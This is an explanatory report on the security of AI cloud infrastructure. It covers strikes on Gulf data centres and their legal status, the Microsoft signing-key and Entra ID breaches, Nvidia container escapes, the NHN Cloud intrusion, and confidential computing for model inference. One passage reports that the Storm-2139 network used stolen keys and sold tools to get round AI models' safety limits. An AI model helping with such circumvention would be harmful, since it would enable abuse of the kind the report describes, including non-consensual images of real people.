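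The war clause probably made less difference than it seems. Without it, the credit would be worth one month's charges for the affected service, while a bank's lost records could be worth far more than its cloud bill. AWS also suspended billing in both regions, which gave customers roughly as much as the largest credit would have. The agreement separately limits claims for lost data, whatever the cause. Large customers negotiate their own contracts and may have obtained better terms, though few providers would willingly insure a customer against war.

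A customer could argue that a provider should foresee attacks when it builds in a region with a history of them. To win, the customer would probably need a contractual promise about how strongly AWS built the site or where it kept spare copies. The argument is weaker after 2 March, because AWS had publicly urged everyone to leave and the customer could also have foreseen attacks.

Customers are responsible for arranging a copy in another region. There is a good reason for this, since AWS lets customers choose where their data stays, and copying a hospital's records to Frankfurt without its consent could have broken Bahraini law. But the common advice to use several zones within one region can leave customers thinking they have done enough. For AI, the consequences depend on whether the model's weights are also stored in another region. A business that used a hosted model could send its prompts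 to another region where the provider keeps the weights. A business that had trained its own model in Bahrain and stored the weights nowhere else would have had to train it again, provided it still had the data.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

Iran has given more than one reason for attacking the Bahrain site. In March, the Iranian news agency Fars said the purpose was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The Revolutionary Guard described a further attack at the start of April as retaliation for assassinations (Ynetnews, *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*). In July, Iran cited an alleged American strike on a nuclear plant under construction (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed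 by Iranian cruise missiles*).

The American military uses AWS. Kahn reports that it runs Anthropic's model Claude on AWS for some intelligence functions, and that several news organisations said the military had used Claude to identify targets during the strikes on Iran. Whether any of that work ran in the Gulf is not public, and AWS declined to comment.

The usual legal test for a military objective comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified it, but many lawyers regard its core targeting rules as binding on every state. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A building that passes this test can be a lawful target even if civilians also use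 it. The attacker must still take precautions, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain.

This test is hard to apply to a cloud because it concerns a particular building, and a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon doesn't establish what the Bahrain servers were doing. AWS has separate regions in the United States for classified American work, which makes it less likely that the Bahrain site was important to the military. But providers can move work between buildings within minutes, and outsiders can't see where it runs. The protocol requires attackers to treat normally civilian objects as civilian when in doubt. If Fars described the purpose accurately, Iran attacked partly to find out what the centres did, but under the law an attacker should check this beforehand.

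Calling the strikes retaliation doesn't help Iran's case either. The protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, and if the site was a military objective, Iran didn't need to justify the attack as a reprisal. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran meant to create hesitation about the UAE's AI infrastructure, but frightening off investors wouldn't normally count as a military advantage.

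Lawyers also disagree about what counts as civilian harm. Deaths and wrecked buildings clearly count. It is less settled whether data is an "object" that the law protects, or how to weigh a day without bank payments against a military gain. If lost data and disrupted services count for little, it seems easier to justify legally a strike on a data centre with few staff, however many people rely on it.

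The law also requires governments to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. This is difficult when a provider runs an army's targeting software in the same data centre that holds a hospital's records, and the hospital usually cannot find out who else uses the data centre.

### Cables in the same war

A customer that moved its computing from Dubai to Frankfurt became more dependent on submarine cables, because every request from a user in the Gulf had to travel to Europe and back. Kahn reports that 17 cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. In March, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, renewed their threats in the Red Sea. Doug Madory of the network monitoring company Kentik said that closing both routes at once would be "a globally disruptive event" and that he knew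 of no precedent.

Madory was describing a risk, and there is much less evidence about cables in this war than about data centres. Cables in these waters can also fail without being attacked. In September 2025, cuts in the Red Sea slowed traffic on Microsoft's Azure. Traffic can usually take another route with some delay, but repairs require a ship to stay in one place for days, which is hard to arrange during fighting. The UAE has several cable systems, but many land near Fujairah on its east coast and so share some of the same risks.

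### Walls, bunkers and other countries

Data centres have fences, cameras and guards to stop people on the ground. Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, estimates that perimeter walls and protection for servers would add 5 to 7% to the cost of a site, according to the Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. Even if the estimate is right, the servers aren't the easiest thing to hit. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the Financial Times that destroying some of the chillers, the machines that cool the building, can take a data centre fully offline.

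The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* puts the price of a concrete shelter large enough for an average data centre at about $200 million, excluding power, cooling and servers. That is affordable for a building full of accelerators, but an underground site must still get rid of its heat, so part of the cooling system will probably remain exposed.

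Air defence would protect the chillers too. Marks notes in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that the Gulf states already defend oil refineries and desalination plants, and asks whether they will also defend data centres or exclude them as commercial property. Defending them would make a government responsible for part of a cloud company's physical security. Because interceptors are limited, the government would also have to decide which buildings to protect first.

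Spreading machines over more countries avoids that choice. According to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026), analysts in March expected Europe to gain as businesses stored data in more places, and the UAE to keep investing, abroad if necessary. Soliman has argued against moving AI work out of the Gulf. Serving a finished model is fairly easy to spread out, since each site needs only a copy of the weights. Training a large model is harder to spread out, because the accelerators exchange data constantly and developers usually put them close together. A copy of the weights in Europe wouldn't replace the machines at a planned campus in Abu Dhabi, which would draw five gigawatts, including one set aside for OpenAI's Stargate UAE project.

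## Three breaches and who was responsible for each

The drones in the Gulf destroyed customers' data. An intruder who wants to read data, copy a model or use the machines for free has to get past the sign-in system or the software that separates customers from one another. Providers and customers share responsibility for this protection, and both rely on other companies' software, so a breach may be the fault of the provider, a supplier or the customer. In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read American officials' email with a key stolen from Microsoft. In 2025, the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia software that many AI clouds use. Criminals have also run hosted models with keys that customers had left exposed online.

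### Microsoft's stolen signing key

When someone signs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system checks the password and issues a token, a piece of data that works like a visitor's pass. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key. After that, the email service checks only the signature, so anyone who has the key can make a valid token for any user without knowing the password.

In May 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began forging login tokens with a signing key from 2016. The victims included 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private experts. The US commerce secretary, the ambassador to China and a congressman were among those affected. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least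 six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The key could have opened essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, so the number of victims depended on whose mail the group wanted to read. Every organisation using the service therefore relied on Microsoft to keep this one key secret.

Two mistakes made the stolen key more useful to the thief. Microsoft had made the key for consumer accounts such as Hotmail and meant to retire it in March 2021. By then Microsoft replaced the keys for business accounts automatically, but still replaced consumer keys by hand. In 2021 it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether because the manual process had been linked to a major outage, and it had no alarm to warn that a key in use was getting old. As a result, the old key still worked when the thief used it.

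Microsoft's other mistake was letting a consumer key work on government mailboxes. At customers' request, it had started listing its consumer and business keys in one place, but it hadn't properly updated the software that was supposed to tell them apart.

### Why the logs mattered

A customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion. Its security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual activity in a log of who had opened which mailbox. The alert went off in mid-June, and the department contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices. It didn't recognise its own key on the forged passes until 26 June. The Cyber Safety Review Board dates the cancellation of the key to 24 June, before this discovery, and doesn't explain the order. The group switched to phishing almost immediately after the cancellation, which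 suggests that cancelling the key worked.

The State Department had this log, which exposed Microsoft's failure, only because it paid extra for Microsoft's premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had that licence. Microsoft turned on detailed logging for them once it knew about the intrusion, but it couldn't give them records for the earlier weeks because it hadn't collected any.

This made it hard for the other victims to learn what they had lost. Microsoft first gave the Commerce Department 21 June as the date the group got in, but logs it provided later showed access on 6 June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent its first two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft's early advice suggested theft from phones. Microsoft's own standard logs went back only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun before the official start date of 15 May.

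Better logs alone wouldn't have exposed the group everywhere. The State Department had three years' experience of writing alerts for this kind of activity, and the board heard that few organisations studied the log in detail. A small company would struggle to do so. Free logs would help it investigate after a warning, but somebody else, most plausibly the provider, would have to give that warning.

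Even the warnings sometimes failed. Microsoft emailed Congressman Don Bacon to suggest a new password. He thought the email looked fraudulent and changed his password without using the link, but a new password doesn't protect against forged passes, which work without one. A month later, the FBI explained what had happened.

### The board's verdict

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It based this partly on protections that other large providers had and Microsoft lacked. Google recorded many of its tokens in a database when it issued them, so it could recognise a forgery. Amazon's system tied each signature to one specific action, and Oracle gave each tenant its own pair of keys. Each practice the board recommended was already used by at least one large provider.

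The board learned about these systems from the companies that run them, so the comparison may make Microsoft's rivals look better than they are. The verdict doesn't depend on the comparison, though, because Microsoft was already replacing its business keys automatically. It knew how to avoid the first mistake but had put off doing so for consumer accounts.

The board also criticised what Microsoft told its customers. In September 2023, Microsoft said that the group had probably stolen the key from a snapshot of a crashed computer's memory that had ended up somewhere less secure. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of any such snapshot, but it didn't correct the explanation until March 2024. It told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, with good reason, because customers who believe that the provider has found and closed a hole will judge the remaining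 risk differently from those who know it might still be open. Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses and still didn't know how the key got out.

The board could recommend changes but not order them. It recommended that providers log all access to customers' data, including access by the provider's own staff, and give customers those logs free for at least six months. It also recommended that the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, check each year which protections the large providers used and publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer.

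### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft launched a company-wide programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Its remedies, according to SecurityWeek and Microsoft, match the failures fairly closely:

| Failure in 2023 | Reported remedy |
|---|---|
| Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, then stopped | By April 2025, automatic replacement, with all token-signing keys in protected hardware or confidential virtual machines |
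| Services checked tokens with differing software | By November 2025, one standard library checks more than 94% of business sign-in tokens within Microsoft |
| One key covered too many accounts | By November 2025, separate keys for many purposes |
| Logs didn't go back far enough | A two-year retention policy for security logs |
| Providers often kept quiet about flaws that customers didn't have to fix | 53 such flaws published between January and November 2025 |

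Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds that phishing-resistant sign-in methods now protect 99.97% of the company's user-device combinations and that it has removed 1.4 million unused apps. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as reached, three as nearly complete and twelve as well advanced. The programme had 28 objectives in April 2025. If it still has 28, the other ten were less advanced more than two and a half years after the launch.

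These are Microsoft's own figures. Even if the standard library checks 94% of tokens, other software checks the remaining 6%, and an intruder needs only one service that checks badly. Soon after the report came out, Joyce (2024), a member of the board, credited Microsoft in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant effort on its old systems, but the next serious flaw also turned up in old systems.

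In July 2025, Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in system for organisations. Entra ID keeps a separate directory of accounts, called a tenant, for each customer. *One Token to rule them all* explains that Microsoft's services used undocumented tokens to act on users' behalf, and that one old interface didn't properly check which tenant a token came from. With a token from a test account, Mollema could have acted as an administrator of almost any organisation that used Entra ID. The separate Microsoft clouds that some governments have were probably out of reach.

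No setting would have protected a customer, and an intruder who only read the directory would have left no trace in the victim's logs. Changes usually left a record, but it looked as if a real administrator had made them. Microsoft installed a fix worldwide three days after Mollema's report, added more protections in August and published a notice on 4 September. Mollema published the details on 17 September.

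Microsoft found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw, but customers can't check this because the old interface kept no detailed log of what users read. Practical 365's *Death by Token* points out that the flaw had gone unnoticed throughout the Secure Future Initiative. As in 2023, a service accepted a genuine signature without properly checking whether it belonged to the right set of accounts. Microsoft responded much better the second time, but an outsider still had to find the problem.

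### Containers and virtual machines

AI clouds often run customers' programs in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs, and the server's operating system limits which other files, programs and devices the program can reach. All the containers on a server share the core of that operating system, called the kernel. Containers start quickly and waste little memory, so a provider can fit many on one expensive server.

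Each virtual machine has its own kernel. A tenant can take complete control of that kernel and still have no power over the physical server, because the hypervisor separates the two. Containers share a kernel, which accepts hundreds of kinds of request from their programs, and a mistake in handling any of them may let a program escape its container. A hypervisor can also have flaws, but it usually offers far fewer functions, so there are fewer places for such a mistake.

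| | What tenants on one server share | What a hostile tenant must defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Containers only | The kernel and everything below it | The kernel's limits, or a helper program with power over the server |
| Virtual machines | The hypervisor and the hardware | The hypervisor or the hardware |
| Containers inside separate virtual machines | The hypervisor and the hardware | The container's limits, then the hypervisor or the hardware |
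| Bare machine | Nothing on the server at that moment | The provider's network or management systems |

Accelerators make containers harder to isolate. A program in a container can't normally reach the server's hardware, so a helper has to connect it to the accelerator and its driver. Nvidia supplies this helper, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, and part of it runs with full control of the server whenever a container starts.

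### The flaw in Nvidia's toolkit

According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit accepted settings from the container it was about to confine. A malicious container could use this flaw to take control of the whole server. If other tenants had containers there, the intruder could read or alter their data and copy their models. The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9 out of 10.

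Wiz reported the flaw to Nvidia on 17 May 2025 through a hacking contest in Berlin. Nvidia published its security notice on 15 July, with a corrected version and a setting that turned off the faulty part. Wiz published a working demonstration two days later, which left cloud companies little time to install the fix first. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the flaw's entry in the standard public catalogue, shows that CISA recorded no known exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 18 July.

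Wiz didn't name any cloud company on which this flaw had exposed customers. It described the toolkit as the backbone of managed AI services at all the major cloud providers, and considered the danger greatest where customers run their own containers on shared accelerators. Briefly's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services*, a short summary of the press coverage, says the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. That figure is a poor guide to how many customers were in danger from other customers. A company that runs only its own containers on a rented server it doesn't share would not face that danger, although it could still have installed a malicious container from elsewhere.

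The evidence for the general problem is stronger. Earlier in 2025, Wiz showed that similar escapes from containers gave access to customers' data at Replicate, which hosts AI models, and at the cloud company DigitalOcean. In 2024, it had found another flaw in the same Nvidia toolkit, with similar consequences. Wiz sells cloud security products and gains from alarming findings, but Nvidia confirmed the 2025 flaw and warned in its own notice of stolen data, altered data and loss of service.

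Responsibility is more divided here than in the Microsoft case. Nvidia wrote the faulty code, and only Nvidia could correct it for everyone. But a cloud company that ran different customers' containers on one server, with no other barrier between them, had chosen to rely on that code. Wiz concludes that containers aren't a strong security barrier and recommends adding at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. If each customer had had its own virtual machine, a hostile customer could have used the flaw to take control only of the virtual machine it was already renting.

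A correction from Nvidia also does nothing until the provider or, on some rented servers, the tenant installs it.

### Similar flaws in 2026

Virtual machines have had failures too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw that let a virtual machine read the memory of the physical server it ran on. The attack worked on the live service of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, but running code on the server worked only in laboratory tests. Reading memory alone could still leak any model weights or access keys that pass through it.

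The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that researchers got around the error correction in an Nvidia workstation card's memory and gained full control of the host computer. They used a Rowhammer attack, which accesses one part of a memory chip so intensively that values stored in neighbouring parts change. Large AI data centres mostly use accelerators with a different kind of memory, so the result may not apply to them.

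The most serious case so far is an actual attack on NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. The company announced on 6 December that an intruder had exploited flaws in Nvidia's GPU drivers. According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026), the intruder reached a container, and malicious code later turned up on some hypervisors. Some customers' virtual servers had communicated with outside addresses. NHN Cloud hasn't confirmed any theft of personal data.

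TMTPost's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞* gives a slightly different account, in which the intruder used the driver flaws to break into the hypervisor. If the intruder had to find a separate way out of the container, fixing the drivers would only partly protect other providers. If the driver flaws gave direct access to the hypervisor, virtual machines with accelerators may be less secure than ordinary ones.

Who was at fault depends on which flaws the intruder used, and NHN Cloud hasn't disclosed that. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) notes that Nvidia published five serious driver flaws on 30 September. The first intrusion attempt came on 29 November. If the intruder used one of those five, NHN Cloud had 60 days to install the fix. If Nvidia hadn't yet fixed the flaw, NHN Cloud could have done much less. Other cloud providers that use Nvidia's drivers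 also need to know which flaw it was, because they may be running the same version.

The Atlantic Council's *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026) found existing ways of disclosing and fixing cloud flaws inadequate for AI, and this case supports that view. AI tools may be increasing the number of flaws that need fixing, but the evidence is mixed. SemiAnalysis' *Most Neoclouds Suck at Security* (2026) expected a record number of published Linux kernel flaws in August, but June's count was about average, and the overall rise wasn't statistically significant.

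### Running models on someone else's account

A business that uses a hosted model gets an access key, a long string of characters that its software sends with every request. The provider bills the key's owner for all use of the key. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, where anyone can find and copy them.

According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of a network the company calls Storm-2139 collected exposed customer credentials from public sources and used them to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Some members wrote tools to get around the models' safety limits, and others sold access to those tools, often at several prices. The buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Candid.Technology's *Microsoft starts naming miscreants in its AI service abuse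 lawsuits* confirms that the stolen keys belonged to paying customers.

Microsoft discovered the scheme in July 2024, according to teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*. The article also reports evidence that the network targeted services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google. In December, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, which let it seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

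The lawsuit closed a website and prompted suspected members to email Microsoft's lawyers blaming one another. But a civil judgment is hard to enforce against someone in Iran, and the other sellers can still find new keys the same way. Suing also takes months, while cancelling a stolen key stops the theft at once.

How much the network stole is unclear. One of the emails to Microsoft's lawyers described a relay service with more than 3,500 users and suggested that the thefts might run to millions of dollars. The sender was anonymous and may have been a rival or a member of the network, so neither figure is reliable. They are at least consistent with each other. Suppose each of 3,500 users made 100 images a day and the provider charged 4 cents an image:

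3,500 × 100 × $0.04 = $14,000 a day

At that rate the bill would pass $2 million in about five months. If the network spread the work over 20 customers' keys, each customer would lose $700 a day. A small firm would notice that quickly, but a large one might attribute it to growing use by its own staff.

It isn't clear from Microsoft's description who paid. Cloud contracts usually make customers responsible for their own accounts by default. The provider can waive the bill, but it then loses what it spent supplying the computing. If that was half the price charged, the provider would lose $7,000 by waiving a $14,000 bill and make a $7,000 profit by collecting it. A provider that always collected would therefore profit from thefts it might have stopped.

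Customers can prevent much of this by keeping keys out of published code, replacing them regularly and using short-lived credentials where the provider offers them. This is difficult for a large organisation. Microsoft, for example, has a continuing programme to find and remove secrets from its own code and settings.

The provider can also search public sites for exposed keys, as criminals can, and cancel any it finds. It can look for sudden changes in how a customer uses a key, and give each new account a spending limit. In the example, a limit of $100 a day would cut each customer's loss by six-sevenths. But a limit also cuts off the customer's own users once it is reached, so a customer running a busy chatbot can't set one very low.

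### Fault and loss

In none of these cases did the loss fall only on those who could have prevented it:

| Case | Who could have prevented it | Who bore the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's signing key, 2023 | Microsoft | Mostly the organisations and people whose email the group read |
| Entra ID flaw, 2025 | Microsoft | No known victims |
| Nvidia container flaw, 2025 | Nvidia, and cloud companies that relied on containers alone | No known victims |
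| NHN Cloud, 2026 | Nvidia, and NHN Cloud if a correction was available | NHN Cloud and its customers |
| Storm-2139 | Customers, and to some extent the AI providers | Whoever paid the bills, and the people in the images |

The mismatch is clearest in the signing key breach. The State Department did more than almost any other customer to protect itself and still lost 60,000 emails. Microsoft paid for the investigation and repairs, and its reputation suffered, but the stolen secrets belonged to its customers.

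Economists often argue that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, because that party will then weigh the full cost of carelessness. Suppose a protection costs a provider $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a major theft from 5% to 1%. A theft would cost the provider $100 million and its customers $900 million.

| | Yearly loss avoided | Less the cost of protection |
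|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 4% × $1 billion = $40 million | $30 million gain |
| The provider alone | 4% × $100 million = $4 million | $6 million loss |

The protection is worth four times what it costs, but a provider that considered only its own accounts wouldn't buy it unless it bore at least a quarter of the total loss. Contracts often reduce the provider's share. BizTechReports' *Neoclouds Not Ready for AI Networking* (2026) relays Omdia's finding that more than a third of neoclouds minimise their contractual liability. The same research found that 43% of neoclouds were looking for network engineers and security specialists to fill urgent gaps.

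A provider might still protect its customers well to avoid losing them. A neocloud with many rivals should have this incentive, but it is weaker for Amazon and Microsoft in Britain, where few customers switch.

If providers had to pay for all use of stolen keys, customers would have little reason to guard their keys. Splitting the cost seems fairer when a key is exposed. The customer could pay up to a modest limit, and the provider could pay the rest if it had ignored obvious signs of theft. Banks in many countries treat stolen payment cards in roughly this way.

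Suppliers are harder to hold responsible, because a tenant usually has no contract with Nvidia for the software on its provider's servers. The tenant can complain only to the provider, which may answer that the flaw was Nvidia's. Before signing, a tenant can ask whether other customers' containers will share its server, how quickly the provider installs fixes for serious flaws, and who pays if a fix is late. Large AI developers can probably negotiate these terms, but a business that signs up on a website has to accept the standard ones.

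Contracts don't cover some of the harm. The people in Storm-2139's images weren't customers of anyone in the chain and had no key to guard. The 2023 intrusion may have shown China's government how American officials were preparing for a visit to Beijing. Money can't repair harm like this, so it matters more that someone checks the protections before a theft, as the board wanted CISA to do every year.

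## Hiding models and data from the provider itself

Inspections and contracts can make a provider more careful, but the people and software that run its machines can usually still read the prompts and weights being processed. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist but aren't yet practical at this scale, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

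With confidential computing, the machine decrypts the data only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a hospital sends a patient's notes to a chatbot whose developer rents servers from a cloud company.

1. At the factory, the chipmaker builds a secret signing key into the processor. This is the hardware root of trust, and every later step depends on nobody else having the key.
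2. When the chatbot's server starts, the processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory. The operating system and hypervisor can't read that memory, and the processor turns off debugging tools that could look inside.
3. The hardware measures the software that it loads into the area. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program.
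4. The hardware writes the fingerprints into a report, adds a public key that the area has just created, and signs the result. This is attestation.
5. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of software it has approved. If they match, it sends the key to the weights, locked so that only the protected area can open it.
6. The hospital's software checks the report too, then encrypts the notes so that only the protected area can read them. The model runs, and the area encrypts the answer before sending it back.
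7. The software erases the notes, the answer and the keys it used for them. The weights stay in memory for the next request.

The hardware does little to enforce the erasure, so the hospital relies on the program having no instruction to save the notes. Attestation proves which program is running, but somebody still has to read the program to confirm that it contains no such instruction.

### Hiding the prompt and hiding the weights

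The hospital wants to hide its notes from both the cloud company and the developer. The developer wants to hide its weights from both the cloud company and the hospital. A system can protect one without protecting the other. For example, if the cloud company's web server decrypts the notes before passing them into the protected area, the cloud company can read the notes even though the weights stay hidden.

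| Party | What it wants to hide | From whom | Whom or what it must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Prompt and answer | Cloud company and developer | Chipmaker, and the program in the protected area |
| Developer | Weights | Cloud company and users | Chipmaker, the program, and whoever runs the key service |
| Cloud company | Nothing of its own | | Chipmaker, if it promises the others that it can't look |

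A user who can't inspect the program also has to trust the developer, who may have written it to keep a copy of every prompt.

On Amazon's Bedrock, by contrast, the developer has to trust AWS's assurances about how well it guards the weights. With attestation, the developer could itself check the server's software before releasing the key.

### The design in Anthropic's paper

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the protected area, including the host's operating system, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Inside the protected area, a generic program fetches, decrypts and runs a model. The program contains no secrets of its own, so anyone can read its code. The cloud company's software starts the program and carries encrypted traffic in and out through one narrow channel.

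How well the weights are protected depends largely on where the developer runs its key service. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice, because it may already be able to check attestation reports. But the cloud company could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights itself. A thief who took over the developer's administrator account could also decrypt them after editing one rule. Running the service on the developer's own machine avoids both dangers but requires some difficult engineering, and a mistake in checking the reports would let an impostor get the key. The service can also run inside the protected area, so that the key never leaves. According to the paper, models at the two highest of RAND's security levels need this last arrangement.

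The parties also need to know that the running program matches the source code they have read. A reproducible build lets each of them build the program from the source code and get an identical file with an identical fingerprint. If only the developer builds the program, neither the cloud company nor the hospital can rule out an extra instruction that copies prompts.

After engineers replace a flawed program, the old version can still produce a genuine signed report. Unless someone removes the old version's fingerprint from the approved list, an intruder can run that version, exploit its flaw and obtain the weights.

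The design covers only the running of a finished model. A thief could still get the weights from a careless backup, or from an unencrypted copy left over from training, without attacking the protected area. The design is also only a set of principles. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system of the same kind, notes that Anthropic's paper came with no implementation that others could deploy.

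### Which accelerators support it

Intel's processors have had protected areas since 2015, but a model runs mainly on accelerators, which have their own memory. Ideally, the accelerator also has a protected area and receives the prompt and weights in encrypted form. If it doesn't, the main processor's protected area can take sole control of the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this fallback isn't fully secure, partly because the data travels between the two chips unencrypted.

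Nvidia was the only maker with full support on the chip in a survey from early 2026 by elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*:

| Accelerator | Protection |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2023) | On the chip, though it restricts access to its memory instead of encrypting it |
| Nvidia Blackwell | On the chip, and it also encrypts traffic between accelerators |
| AMD Instinct | None on the chip, but it can have an encrypted link to a protected area on the main processor |
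| Google TPU | Secure start-up and a root of trust, but no memory encryption on the chip |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | No memory encryption on the chip, but AWS isolates the server and can attest its software before decrypting weights |

The situation is probably similar at the end of 2026. When Apple moved some of its private AI service into Google's data centres this year, it used Nvidia's accelerators there, although Google has many of its own. In a technical description of its own private AI service, Google calls the privacy and security of its TPU platform "comparable to a typical" protected area. But at a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed to elsiejang1 that TPUs didn't yet support confidential computing on the chip.

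This matters most to developers that use several kinds of chip. Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs, and a thief needs to steal only the least protected copy. Anthropic could keep its most valuable weights on Nvidia hardware alone, but then it couldn't run those models on chips from Google and Amazon, its two largest suppliers.

The protection also slows computation somewhat, mainly because the main processor and the accelerator must encrypt the data they pass to each other. Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model requests, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Some of these researchers were from Phala, which sells private AI services. The result may not hold for a very large model spread across many accelerators.

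For the chatbot in the earlier example, which needs 1,000 accelerators at $2 an hour, a 7% loss of speed would mean renting about 75 more:

1,000 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 1,075

That adds $1.3 million to a yearly bill of $17.5 million, much less than a full set of spares on a second cloud would cost. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a developer that already has Nvidia's chips.

### Private services from Apple, Google and others

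Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It began in 2024 on Apple's own chips and in Apple's buildings. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some of the work would run in Google's data centres, the first time the service had extended beyond Apple's buildings. According to CIO Dive, Apple relies there on Google's Titan security chip, Intel processors with protected areas and Nvidia's accelerators.

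Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists the requirements Apple kept for the move. The servers must keep nothing after a request, and no staff may have special access while the servers run. Outsiders must be able to verify the software. Apple also requires "non-targetability", meaning an attacker can't steer a chosen person's requests to a machine the attacker controls. To support this, requests pass through relays that hide who sent them. As of July, Apple was still rolling out the Google part as a preview and hadn't disclosed which regions it used, according to InfoQ (2026).

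Google's service, Private AI Compute, does similar work for its Pixel phones. Google owns the building, the accelerators (TPUs), the model and the software. The main processors use AMD's protected areas, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, but Google designed the protection around the TPUs itself. A user who wants protection from Google therefore depends partly on hardware that Google made. *OpenPcc* criticises the service because outsiders can't inspect the source code or the finished program.

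Google hired a security firm, NCC Group (2025), to review the system. Ten consultants did 100 days of work, which covered the TPU platform but not the AMD-based one. A review like this is useful evidence about the version the consultants saw, but a user can't repeat it to check the version that will process their next prompt.

Microsoft rents out confidential virtual machines on Azure, and Amazon and Google have comparable products. The provider supplies only the protected area, so the tenant has to build the rest, manage the keys and approve the software.

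Large AI developers are starting to offer the finished service to businesses. OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers on 25 November 2026 and hasn't published a price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI is still adding the protected hardware it would need for a wider release. The Canadian developer Cohere announced a similar product in September. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish all the software that serves the model, so that auditors can check that nothing records or leaks data.

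Such services may also protect users' chats from court-ordered disclosure. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, in which the court compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million users' chats. A company that can't read prompts and doesn't keep them has much less to hand over.

Hiding prompts from the developer makes it harder to catch misuse. Somebody planning an attack may spread the work over many innocent-looking requests, and a system that doesn't store requests can't connect them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes that automated software look for patterns across requests and report only the type and severity of a problem. The customer keeps either the content or the keys to it. OpenAI's staff don't see flagged content, except images that may show child sexual abuse, which the company retains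 for manual review. Anthropic, which had required 30 days' retention for its strongest models, announced a scheme in September that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys. Automatic warnings go to the customer without review by Anthropic's staff.

These schemes determine who may read stored conversations, which is separate from protecting a prompt while the model runs. They also make the developer rely on customers to investigate themselves. That seems reasonable for a hospital, but much less so for a company set up to misuse the model.

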